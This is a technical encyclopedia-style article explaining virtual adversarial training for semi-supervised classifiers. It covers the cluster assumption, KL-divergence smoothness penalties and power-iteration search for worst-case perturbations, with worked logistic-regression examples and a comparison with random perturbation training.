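# Virtual adversarial training: local smoothness, the cluster assumption and robustness to small input changes

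## Classifiers, unlabelled data and the cluster assumption

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) is a method for training classifiers, usually neural networks, so that a small change to an input changes the prediction only slightly. It adds a penalty to the training loss that measures, for each training input, how far the predicted class probabilities can move when the input shifts by at most a fixed small distance. Computing the penalty requires no labels, so VAT is mainly used when labelled examples are scarce and unlabelled ones are plentiful. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. VAT is closely related to adversarial training, which researchers use to make classifiers resist deliberate tampering with their inputs.

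### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier here is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a probability for each of $K$ possible classes. For example, a greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 pixel intensities, and a digit classifier turns that list into ten non-negative numbers that sum to one. These probabilities are usually written $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the class and $\theta$ the network's adjustable parameters. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability.

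The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two leading classes tie. The classifier labels inputs on one side "3" and inputs on the other side "8". If each input consists of only two numbers, the boundary is a curve in the plane. With 784 numbers it is a surface that can't be drawn, but the two-dimensional picture is still a fair guide to most of the arguments about VAT.

Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower a loss, usually the negative log-likelihood. This loss is a sum over only the examples whose class is known, and each contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. When there are few such examples, a flexible network can fit them all with many different boundaries, and the loss provides no basis for choosing among them.

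### What unlabelled data can add

An example is labelled if someone has recorded its class and unlabelled if not. Labelling usually takes human time, while raw images or recordings are often easy to collect, so it is common to have a very small labelled set and a very large unlabelled one. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (Qi and Luo, 2019) surveys this situation. Semi-supervised learning means training on both sets together.

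Grandvalet and Bengio (2005), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, show that unlabelled data have no effect on the ordinary likelihood. The class probabilities at an unlabelled point sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the point gives training nothing to improve. The locations of inputs are evidence about their classes only if one assumes a link between the two. Grandvalet and Bengio add that no such assumption suits every problem. The designer of a method therefore has to choose one, and any faults in that assumption carry over to the method.

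VAT's users most often rely on the cluster assumption to link unlabelled data to the classifier. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, credits Seeger (2000) with proposing it. In one version, the inputs form dense groups and points in the same group share a class. In the other, the classifier's boundary should run through regions where data are sparse. Later authors usually cite Chapelle and Zien (2005), *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, for the second version. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) use both in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*.

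Suppose a scatter plot shows a thousand points in two dense clouds, one on the left and one on the right, with almost nothing between them. Only two points are labelled, a red one in the left cloud and a blue one in the right. A vertical line through the gap separates the two labelled points, but so does a slanted line that puts a third of the left cloud on the blue side. The labels alone give no reason to prefer either line, but we can choose between them using the other 998 points and the cluster assumption. If each cloud contains a single class, the slanted line misclassifies every point it cuts off from the left cloud, so the boundary should lie in the gap.

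Mey and Loog relate the cluster assumption to a more basic smoothness assumption, that two inputs close together probably share an output. "Close" can mean a short straight-line distance, but under the cluster assumption two points are close if they belong to the same cluster, even if they are at opposite ends of it. VAT uses straight-line distance, and a later section explains how its predictions come to be consistent across whole clusters.

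Grandvalet and Bengio built a test case in which the cluster assumption is false. The inputs form two round clouds in a 50-dimensional space, and the class depends on whether an input's second coordinate exceeds its first. The true boundary runs through the middle of both clouds, so the gap between them does not separate the classes. Real data can also violate the assumption. For example, face photographs may cluster by person when the classes of interest are facial expressions.

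### Conditional entropy minimisation

To turn the assumption into something a computer can minimise, Grandvalet and Bengio proposed to train the classifier to be confident on unlabelled inputs. Their measure of unconfidence is the conditional entropy, averaged here over $n$ unlabelled inputs:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid x_i,\theta)\,\ln p(k \mid x_i,\theta).$$

With its minus sign, the inner sum is 0.69 for a two-class prediction of (0.5, 0.5), the largest value possible, and 0.06 for (0.99, 0.01). Predictions are near-even close to the decision boundary, so more points have high entropy when the boundary crosses a dense cloud than when it runs through the gap. Adding $H$ to the loss with a chosen weight therefore tends to push the boundary out of the clouds. The labelled examples are still needed, because a classifier that put every input in the same class with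 full confidence would have zero entropy.

Grandvalet and Bengio chose this quantity because entropy measures how much the classes overlap, and earlier theory had found that unlabelled examples are less informative when the classes overlap more. They also warned that the average fails for "wiggly functions" that change abruptly between data points. VAT later supplied the smoothness needed to avoid this problem.

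### Measuring a change in prediction and a change in input

Any statement that a prediction "barely moves" when the input "barely moves" needs two measures, one for each side.

For predictions, the VAT papers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same classes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a classifier assigns (0.9, 0.1) to an image and (0.6, 0.4) to a slightly altered copy. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)$, or about 0.23. Swapping the distributions gives about 0.31, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also shrinks faster than the change in the distribution. For example, a move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.88, 0.12) gives a divergence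 of only about 0.002.

A norm measures the size of the difference between an input and its altered copy. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the difference, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an input contains every point within distance $\epsilon$ of it. This ball is round in the L2 norm. In the L-infinity norm it is a cube, so each pixel of an image can change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others.

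A radius is nearly meaningless unless its norm is given, because the same number allows very different changes in L-infinity and L2. For example, changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in L-infinity and 2.8 in L2.

The Lipschitz property ties the two sides together. A function $f$ is globally Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le L\,\|u - v\|$$

for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$. The function $f(x) = 3x$ has constant 3. The smallest constant that works is, as Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, puts it, a measure of the worst-case sensitivity of the output to small input changes.

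The local version is a weaker condition. *Virtual Mixup Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) defines $f$ as locally Lipschitz if each point $x_0$ has a neighbourhood in which $\|f(x) - f(x_0)\| \le L\|x - x_0\|$. Both the neighbourhood and the constant $L$ may differ from point to point. The function $x^2$ has no global constant, because its slope grows without limit, but within 0.1 of $x_0 = 1$ it satisfies the condition with $L = 2.1$.

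Ordinary networks are Lipschitz in the strict sense. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) derives a bound for each layer and notes that the whole network's constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For the eight main layers of AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, the bounds multiply to roughly 790,000. This upper limit may be far above the true sensitivity, but it rules out very little. The phrase "locally non Lipschitz", which appears for instance in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), is therefore loose usage for a network whose local constant is so large that a small change in the input can change the prediction sharply.

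### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues also showed that such swings happen in practice, even in image classifiers that perform well on new photographs. Given an image and a wrong class, they used optimisation to search for the smallest change, in L2, that makes the network output that class while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. For the networks they studied, they could always find a change too slight to notice easily. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples and described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

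A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation and a much faster way to find them. Their explanation starts with a classifier that multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every coordinate by just $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, which grows with the number of coordinates. With 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the total rises by 7.84, enough to move a two-class logistic classifier's predicted probability from 2% to 98%. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, despite their nonlinear parts, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

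Their recipe for a network follows from this. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss on input $x$ with correct label $y$. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keep only the signs, and take a single step:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. The step stays within an L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$ and needs one extra backward pass through the network, where the earlier search had needed a costly optimisation for every image. That made it practical to generate adversarial examples during training, afresh against the current state of the network. In their version of adversarial training, the loss gives equal weight to the original and the perturbed input:

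$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,J(\theta, x_{\mathrm{adv}}, y).$$

Later forms of adversarial training replace the single step with many small ones.

Adversarial training uses the label $y$ both to find the perturbation and to compute the loss on the perturbed input. Without a label, it cannot search for a perturbation that moves the prediction away from the correct class, so it works only on labelled data.

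VAT removes that dependence by measuring how far the output moves from the model's own current prediction. Suppose the network gives an unlabelled picture probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. VAT looks within the ball for the virtual adversarial perturbation, which is the change to the picture that moves these probabilities the most, as measured by KL divergence. It then trains the network so that this perturbation moves them less. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, explain that the method is called "virtual" because the current prediction acts as a label where the real one is missing.

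With this substitution, the penalty no longer corrects wrong predictions. If the picture actually shows a dog, adversarial training with the correct label pushes the prediction towards dog, while the VAT penalty only holds it steady around the wrong answer. Corrections have to come from the labelled examples, through the ordinary loss. Miyato and colleagues justify the substitution by arguing that the prediction should be close to the truth when labelled examples are numerous, but people most want to use VAT when labelled examples are scarce.

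### From random noise to VAT

The idea of smoothing a network around its training points is much older than adversarial examples. In the early 1990s practitioners already added random noise to inputs during training and found that it could help on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained what the noise was doing. The argument expands the network's output in powers of the noise. Because the noise averages to zero, the first-order terms cancel in the expected squared error, leaving terms that involve squared slopes and second derivatives. The second-derivative part vanishes, to the order that matters, at the minimum of the total error. What remains is the original error plus the noise variance times

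$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

taken over training points $q$, outputs $k$ and input coordinates $i$. For small noise, then, training on jittered inputs amounts to penalising steep slopes at the training points, and one could add the penalty directly and leave out the noise.

Bishop's penalty weights slopes in all input directions equally. The adversarial examples of 2013 and 2014 showed that this could be inadequate, because a network's output may be flat in nearly all directions and still very steep in a few. Miyato and colleagues therefore kept the older aim of making the output smooth around each data point, but penalized changes in the output along the direction where the current model is least smooth.

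The 2015 paper on virtual adversarial training (VAT) defined "local distributional smoothness" as the negative of the worst-case divergence, so higher values meant a smoother model. The 2017 paper kept the name but reversed the sign, making it a penalty to minimize. It also compared VAT with a version that used random perturbations, and its semi-supervised image experiments combined the penalty with Grandvalet and Bengio's conditional entropy term.

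## The penalty and how the worst small perturbation is found

In its 2017 form, VAT trains a network by minimising

$$\ell(\theta) + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N_l+N_{ul}}\sum_{x} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x+r_{\mathrm{vadv}},\theta)\big),$$

where the virtual adversarial perturbation for each input is

$$r_{\mathrm{vadv}} = \underset{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x+r,\hat\theta)\big).$$

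The first term, $\ell(\theta)$, is the negative log-likelihood of the labelled examples. The second is the VAT penalty multiplied by its weight $\alpha$. The sum runs over all $N_l$ labelled and $N_{ul}$ unlabelled inputs. Here $\hat\theta$ is the network's parameters at the current training step, held constant, and $\theta$ is the parameters that the step updates.

The user chooses two numbers, the radius $\epsilon$ and the weight $\alpha$. Miyato and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 1 in all their benchmark experiments and tuned only $\epsilon$.

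Because the penalty compares predictions, it does not depend on how a program stores the weights. In the 2015 paper, Miyato and colleagues illustrated this with linear regression, where the penalty is $\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2/2\sigma^2$, the familiar penalty on squared weights, with $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. If a program stored the cube root of each weight instead, the usual squared-weight penalty would apply to the stored numbers and favour different models, but the VAT penalty would still apply to the weights that multiply the inputs and favour the same models as before.

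### What the gradient leaves out

The parameters affect the divergence in three ways: through the prediction at $x$, through the prediction at the perturbed input, and through the choice of perturbation. An exact gradient would include all three. VAT treats the prediction at $x$ and the perturbation as constants, so its gradient includes only the effect through the prediction at the perturbed input.

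Both omissions came from experiments. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues tried to include the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the parameters, but found it "quite volatile" and could not get effective regularisation with it. When they dropped it, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done in adversarial training, the network generalised better and became smoother by their own measure. Freezing the prediction at $x$ improved generalisation further. The 2017 paper adds that the derivative of the perturbation takes a lot of computation and makes the gradient noisier.

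Danskin's theorem, a standard result about the derivative of a maximum, also gives some theoretical support for holding the perturbation fixed. If $r_{\mathrm{vadv}}$ were the exact and only maximiser, moving it slightly within the ball would not change the divergence to first order, so its derivative would contribute nothing to the gradient. VAT finds the maximiser only approximately, so the argument is not exact.

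No such theorem covers fixing the target, which does change the update. With the target fixed, the gradient is computed to move the perturbed prediction towards the clean one, not the reverse. The clean prediction still shifts, because the same weights produce both. A later section describes a case in which training collapsed without fixed targets.

### Expanding the divergence to second order

VAT cannot find its perturbation from one gradient at the input, as adversarial training does. Let $D(r)$ be the divergence between the predictions at $x$ and at $x+r$. Since $D(0)=0$ and $D$ is never negative, $D$ has a minimum at $r=0$, and because $D$ is smooth, its gradient there is zero. The loss on a known label has no such minimum at $x$, so the fast gradient sign method can use the loss gradient there.

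Since the slope gives no direction, the next thing to look at is the curvature. For small $r$,

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,r^{\top} H\, r,$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ with respect to the coordinates of $r$, taken at $r=0$. The constant and first-order terms of the expansion are both zero.

The best $r$ under this approximation comes from the eigenvectors of $H$, the directions that $H$ stretches without turning. Let $u_1, u_2, \dots$ be perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ as the stretching factors. (None is negative, because $D$ never is.) Any perturbation is a mixture $r=\sum_i a_i u_i$, and then

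$$r^{\top}Hr = \sum_i \lambda_i a_i^2 \;\le\; \lambda_1\sum_i a_i^2 \;\le\; \lambda_1\epsilon^2.$$

A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ along the top eigenvector $u_1$ reaches this bound, so $r_{\mathrm{vadv}} \approx \epsilon u_1$ and the penalty at this input is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$.

When the radius $\epsilon$ is small, the penalty multiplied by its weight $\alpha$ is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\epsilon^2\lambda_1$, so doubling $\epsilon$ has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by four. Miyato and colleagues conclude that tuning either one is enough in that range, but that at larger radii the user should tune both together.

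The Hessian has a simple structure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, prove that it equals the Fisher information matrix of the prediction with respect to the input, a standard statistical measure of how sensitively a distribution responds to a parameter. For a network that ends in a softmax, the function that turns $K$ raw class scores into probabilities, they obtain

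$$H = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J.$$

Here $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $J$ contains the derivative of each class score with respect to each input coordinate.

This expression contains only first derivatives of the network, because the terms with second derivatives sum to zero. $H$ is therefore generally nonzero even for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. The scores of these networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

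The middle matrix in the formula sends the vector of all ones to zero, so $H$ has at most $K-1$ non-zero eigenvalues. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has ten classes and 3,072 numbers per image. To second order, at most nine perpendicular directions in this 3,072-dimensional space can change the prediction, and a perturbation perpendicular to all of them has no effect.

### Power iteration without the Hessian

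For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has about 9.4 million entries. The time to compute its eigenvectors directly grows with the cube of the number of input coordinates, and training would repeat this computation for each image at each step. VAT avoids it with two numerical shortcuts.

The first is power iteration, an old method for finding the top eigenvector of a matrix. Start with a random unit vector $d$, multiply it by $H$, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. To see why this works, write the starting vector as $d=\sum_i c_i u_i$. After $k$ multiplications the vector points along

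$$\sum_i c_i\lambda_i^k u_i,$$

so each round shrinks the share of $u_2$ relative to $u_1$ by the factor $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$. If $\lambda_1$ is ten times $\lambda_2$, one round cuts the unwanted part tenfold. The method fails only if the starting vector is exactly perpendicular to $u_1$, which has probability zero for a random start.

A random starting direction is a poor guess. Zhang and colleagues show that the overlap between a random unit vector and any given direction in $n$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. But the first multiplication by $H$ removes the parts of the guess outside the nine or fewer directions with non-zero eigenvalues, so a single round can improve the guess a great deal.

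The second shortcut is a finite difference, which gives the product $Hd$ without forming $H$. The Hessian describes how the gradient of $D$ changes as $r$ moves, so for a small number $\xi$,

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d) - \nabla_r D(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

The second gradient is zero, and the division by $\xi$ can be skipped because the next operation rescales the vector. One round of power iteration therefore takes a tiny step from $x$ in the direction $d$, computes the gradient of the divergence at that point, and rescales it. Miyato and colleagues set $\xi$ to $10^{-6}$ in all their experiments. In 2015 they didn't use an existing exact method for computing $Hd$ because it was awkward to implement in some of the standard software.

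VAT's finite difference needs one gradient per round, however many classes there are. In *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) look for the same eigenvector in order to attack a trained network, but they multiply by the matrix exactly, which takes a separate gradient for each class. On CIFAR-10, their power iteration took 0.28 seconds, against 1.49 for a full eigendecomposition. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and larger images, the full decomposition was intractable and power iteration took about 48 seconds. Sampling a fifth as many classes cut this to about 3 seconds.

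### The algorithm and its cost

With $K$ now standing for the number of rounds of power iteration, as in the VAT papers, one training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of inputs, labelled or not, compute the network's predictions on them, and store these as fixed targets.
2. For each input, draw a random direction $d$ of length 1.
3. Run the network on $x+\xi d$, compute the KL divergence from the stored prediction, and backpropagate to the input. Rescale the resulting gradient to length 1 and call it $d$. Do this $K$ times.
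4. Set $r_{\mathrm{vadv}} = \epsilon d$.
5. Run the network on $x+r_{\mathrm{vadv}}$, compute the divergence from the stored prediction, and backpropagate to the weights.
6. Add $\alpha$ times this gradient to the gradient of the labelled loss, and update the weights.

Step 3 takes $K$ backpropagations, and step 5 and the labelled loss take one each, for a total of $K+2$. Miyato and colleagues used $K=1$ for their main results because they found little benefit from further rounds. This means three backpropagations where ordinary training has one, and they say the method needs at most three times the computation of training without the penalty.

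The count gives every pass equal weight, although passes may cover different numbers of inputs. In the semi-supervised experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), each step used 32 labelled examples for the ordinary loss and 128 inputs for the penalty. Measured times also depend on the implementation. In *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) found that a CIFAR-10 training epoch with VAT took only 1.37 times as long as an ordinary supervised one.

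The 2017 pseudocode mistakenly sets the perturbation to the rescaled gradient, omitting the factor $\epsilon$ that the formula in the same paper's text includes. Code that follows it literally always uses a radius of 1, whatever the chosen value of $\epsilon$. The 2015 pseudocode includes the factor, as does CleverHans, a software library of attacks on classifiers, whose version also defaults to one round and $\xi=10^{-6}$.

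The method has changed little since. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026), a paper on identifying types of radio signal, repeats the second-order derivation and also uses a single round.

### A worked example with two classes

Logistic regression on two input coordinates is small enough to follow by hand. The classifier gives class 1 the probability

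$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}, \qquad w=(3,4),$$

so $w$ has length 5. Take an input at which $p=0.8$. Its score $w\cdot x+b$ is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, which puts it about 0.28 from the decision boundary. Let $\epsilon=0.1$, so that no allowed perturbation reaches the boundary.

A perturbation $r$ affects the prediction only by changing the score, by $t=w\cdot r$. The second derivative of the divergence with respect to $t$ is $p(1-p)=0.16$. Hence

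$$H = p(1-p)\,ww^{\top} = 0.16\begin{pmatrix}9&12\\12&16\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.44&1.92\\1.92&2.56\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top eigenvector is $w$ scaled to length 1, which is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and its eigenvalue is $0.16\times 25=4$. The other eigenvector, $(0.8,-0.6)$, runs parallel to the boundary. Its eigenvalue is zero, because movement in that direction leaves the score unchanged. The approximate penalty is

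$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.1^2\times 4 = 0.020 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues gave the general formula for this case, $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$ in the present notation.

Power iteration finds the direction in one round because $H$ has only one non-zero eigenvalue. Starting from $d=(1,0)$, the product $Hd$ is $(1.44,1.92)$, which rescales to $(0.6,0.8)$. The finite difference gives the same direction. The gradient of the divergence at $x+r$ is $w$ times the change in the predicted probability. A step of $10^{-6}$ along the first coordinate raises the probability by about $4.8\times10^{-7}$, so the gradient is about $(1.44,1.92)\times10^{-6}$.

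Now compare the estimate of 0.020 with the exact divergence. The perturbation $(0.06,0.08)$ moves the input away from the boundary, raises $p$ from 0.8 to 0.868, and gives a divergence of 0.018. The opposite perturbation, $(-0.06,-0.08)$, moves it towards the boundary, lowers $p$ to 0.708, and gives 0.022. The quadratic approximation cannot distinguish the two, because reversing $r$ leaves $r^{\top}Hr$ unchanged. The difference comes from the third-order term:

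$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)\,t^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}p(1-p)(2p-1)\,t^3.$$

With $t=\pm0.5$, the first term is 0.020 and the second subtracts or adds 0.002.

### Choosing the sign of the eigenvector

If $u_1$ is an eigenvector, so is $-u_1$, with the same eigenvalue. Power iteration converges to whichever of the two is closer to its random start. In the example, $d=(1,0)$ points away from the boundary and $d=(-1,0)$ points towards it. VAT as first published does not correct for this, so about half of its searches return the weaker perturbation.

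Zhao and colleagues noted the sign ambiguity in connection with their attack. They reverse the perturbation if it fails to raise the loss on the correct label, but VAT cannot use this test on unlabelled inputs. Kim and colleagues proposed a test that needs no label, which computes the divergence for both signs and keeps the sign with the larger divergence.

They also proved which sign wins in the case of two-class logistic regression. Their Proposition 2 holds that, for a sufficiently small radius, the virtual adversarial perturbation always moves an input closer to the decision boundary, unless the input is already on it. The proof starts from the fact that the only candidates are $\epsilon w/\|w\|$ and its negative. Suppose the classifier favours class 1, so that $p>\tfrac{1}{2}$. The divergence towards the boundary then exceeds the divergence away from it by

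$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,p(1-p)(2p-1)\,\epsilon^3\|w\|^3$$

plus terms that shrink faster than $\epsilon^3$. This quantity is positive, which settles the matter for small $\epsilon$. In the worked example it comes to 0.004, matching the gap between 0.022 and 0.018.

That gap is small, but the sign affects the update more than it affects the size of the penalty. With the target fixed at 0.8, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the intercept $b$ is the perturbed prediction minus 0.8. For the perturbation towards the boundary it is $0.708-0.8=-0.092$, so gradient descent raises $b$ and the classifier becomes more confident at $x$. For the perturbation away from the boundary it is $0.868-0.8=+0.068$, so gradient descent lowers $b$ and confidence falls. The average of the two is $-0.012$, which matches the derivative of the small-radius penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$. Without the correction,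 the updates to $b$ are right on average, but individual updates point in opposite directions and are several times larger than the average.

Checking both signs takes little extra computation. Shadow, a software library for semi-supervised learning, does it by default with two extra forward passes and no extra backpropagation. It is less clear how much the check improves accuracy. Kim and colleagues say that it helps, but their main comparison with other methods uses FAT, which combines the sign check with a further loss on artificial samples near the boundary, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign check.

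The link between the worst perturbation and the boundary is weaker for deep networks. Kim and colleagues extend their result to two-class ReLU networks, but only for inputs in "normal" linear regions. A region is normal if a straight line from any point in it, drawn along the local gradient of the score toward lower confidence, eventually reaches the boundary. They expect most regions of a reasonably trained network to be normal. In other regions, a small local bump in the class probabilities can make the worst perturbation point away from the boundary. They argue that the VAT penalty reduces this problem by flattening such bumps as training proceeds.

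### Where the approximation breaks

VAT uses the quadratic approximation only to choose the direction of the perturbation, then computes the real divergence at $x+r_{\mathrm{vadv}}$. If the search misses the worst point in the ball, the penalty can therefore only be too small, which makes the network look smoother than it is.

A large radius is the most obvious source of such errors. Zhang and colleagues bound the error of the quadratic formula by a constant times $\epsilon^3$, while the formula grows as $\epsilon^2$, so the guarantee weakens as the radius grows. They measured the error on CIFAR-10 for four adversarially trained networks, with pixel changes of at most 8/255. It ranged from 0.000027 to 0.0017, and they conclude that it is negligible in practice. However, they compare the error with the top eigenvalue rather than with the divergence that the formula estimates, so their ratios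 do not give the formula's relative error.

The perturbations VAT uses in practice are not obviously small. The training commands in *vat tf*, the code for the 2017 experiments, set the L2 radius $\epsilon$ to 10 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on SVHN. *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (2020) treats the need for a small perturbation as a limitation of VAT, and tries to avoid it by searching for the perturbation in a learned compressed representation of the inputs.

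Saturated predictions, in which one class has nearly all the probability, cause a different problem. The appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper shows that the top eigenvalue is at most $2\max_k p_k(1-p_k)\,\|J\|_2^2$, where $\|J\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector. (The main text prints this without the 2, and some two-class classifiers violate that version.) As a prediction approaches certainty, $p_k(1-p_k)$ goes to zero for every class, and the curvature vanishes even if the class scores are still steep. Zhang and colleagues interpret low curvature at a confident input as a sign of robustness. The logistic classifier from the worked example shows how far that can mislead when the radius is not small:

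| Prediction at $x$ | Radius | Quadratic estimate | Exact, towards boundary | Exact, away from boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.040 |

In the last row, the perturbation towards the boundary lowers the prediction from 0.99 to 0.40 and changes the predicted class. The quadratic estimate is about one seventh of the true divergence. The sign also matters far more than at the small radius, since the wrong sign gives a penalty about 21 times too small.

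Power iteration converges slowly when the two largest eigenvalues are close. If $\lambda_2$ is 90% of $\lambda_1$, each round removes only a tenth of the unwanted component, so cutting it tenfold takes 22 rounds. After one round, the direction still depends heavily on the random start and will differ from one training step to the next. This lowers the penalty only slightly, because the second direction raises it nearly as much as the first. If the start consists of equal parts of both, one round already gives 95% of the largest possible quadratic penalty. An unlucky start does more harm when $\lambda_2$ is well below $\lambda_1$ but not negligible. If $\lambda_2$ is half of $\lambda_1$ and the start contains five times as much of $u_2$ as of $u_1$, one round gives only 57%. Miyato and colleagues infer from the success of $K=1$ that the top eigenvalue was far larger than the second in their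 experiments, but they warn that nothing guarantees this for other data or models.

The step $\xi$ must be small for the finite difference to approximate $Hd$, but if it is too small, it can be lost to rounding. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a random step of length $10^{-6}$ changes a typical value by about $2.6\times10^{-9}$. Single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so adding the step to a bright pixel changes nothing. If this happens across the whole image, the two predictions are identical, the gradient is zero, and the search finds no direction. The documentation for Shadow warns that too small a $\xi$ can collapse the perturbation to zero length. Shadow's default $\xi$ is 1.0, a million times the value in the 2017 paper.

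## Worst-case against random perturbations, and the choice of radius

Without power iteration, VAT becomes a simpler method called random perturbation training (RPT). RPT moves each input a distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction and penalises the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the move, again with a fixed target. It needs one fewer backpropagation per step than VAT with one round of power iteration. Miyato and colleagues compared the two methods to find out how much VAT gains from searching for the worst direction.

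### The largest eigenvalue and the average one

At a small radius, the VAT penalty at an input is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$. To get the RPT penalty, write the random perturbation as a mixture $r=\sum_i a_i u_i$ of the $n$ eigenvectors, where $n$ is the number of input coordinates. The squares $a_i^2$ add up to $\epsilon^2$, and a random direction favours none of them, so each averages $\epsilon^2/n$. The average penalty is therefore

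$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}r^{\top}Hr\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lambda_i .$$

So RPT penalises the mean eigenvalue where VAT penalises the largest. (Miyato and colleagues speak of the sum of the eigenvalues, which differs from the mean only by the constant factor $n$.)

In the two-coordinate logistic example, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0, so the RPT penalty averages half the VAT penalty. For images the gap is much wider, because at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues for a CIFAR-10 image can be non-zero. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026), which builds a form of adversarial training on the same matrix, also relies on inputs having far more coordinates than there are classes.

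The mean eigenvalue ranges from $\lambda_1/3072$, when only one eigenvalue is non-zero, to $\lambda_1/341$, when all nine that can be non-zero equal $\lambda_1$. The average RPT penalty on a CIFAR-10 image is therefore between 341 and 3,072 times smaller than the VAT penalty at the same small radius.

Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, separately prove the limit on the number of non-zero eigenvalues and illustrate the insensitive directions with an MNIST test image. They moved the image many steps in a random direction, each time removing the part of the step that would change the prediction. The digit became unreadable noise, but the network still assigned a high probability to the original class.

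A larger weight or radius can make up for the weaker penalty. Since the penalty grows with $\epsilon^2$, matching VAT's penalty on CIFAR-10 would take a radius 18 to 55 times as large, if the quadratic approximation held at that distance. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues searched radii from 1 to 50 for RPT and from 0.05 to 5 for VAT.

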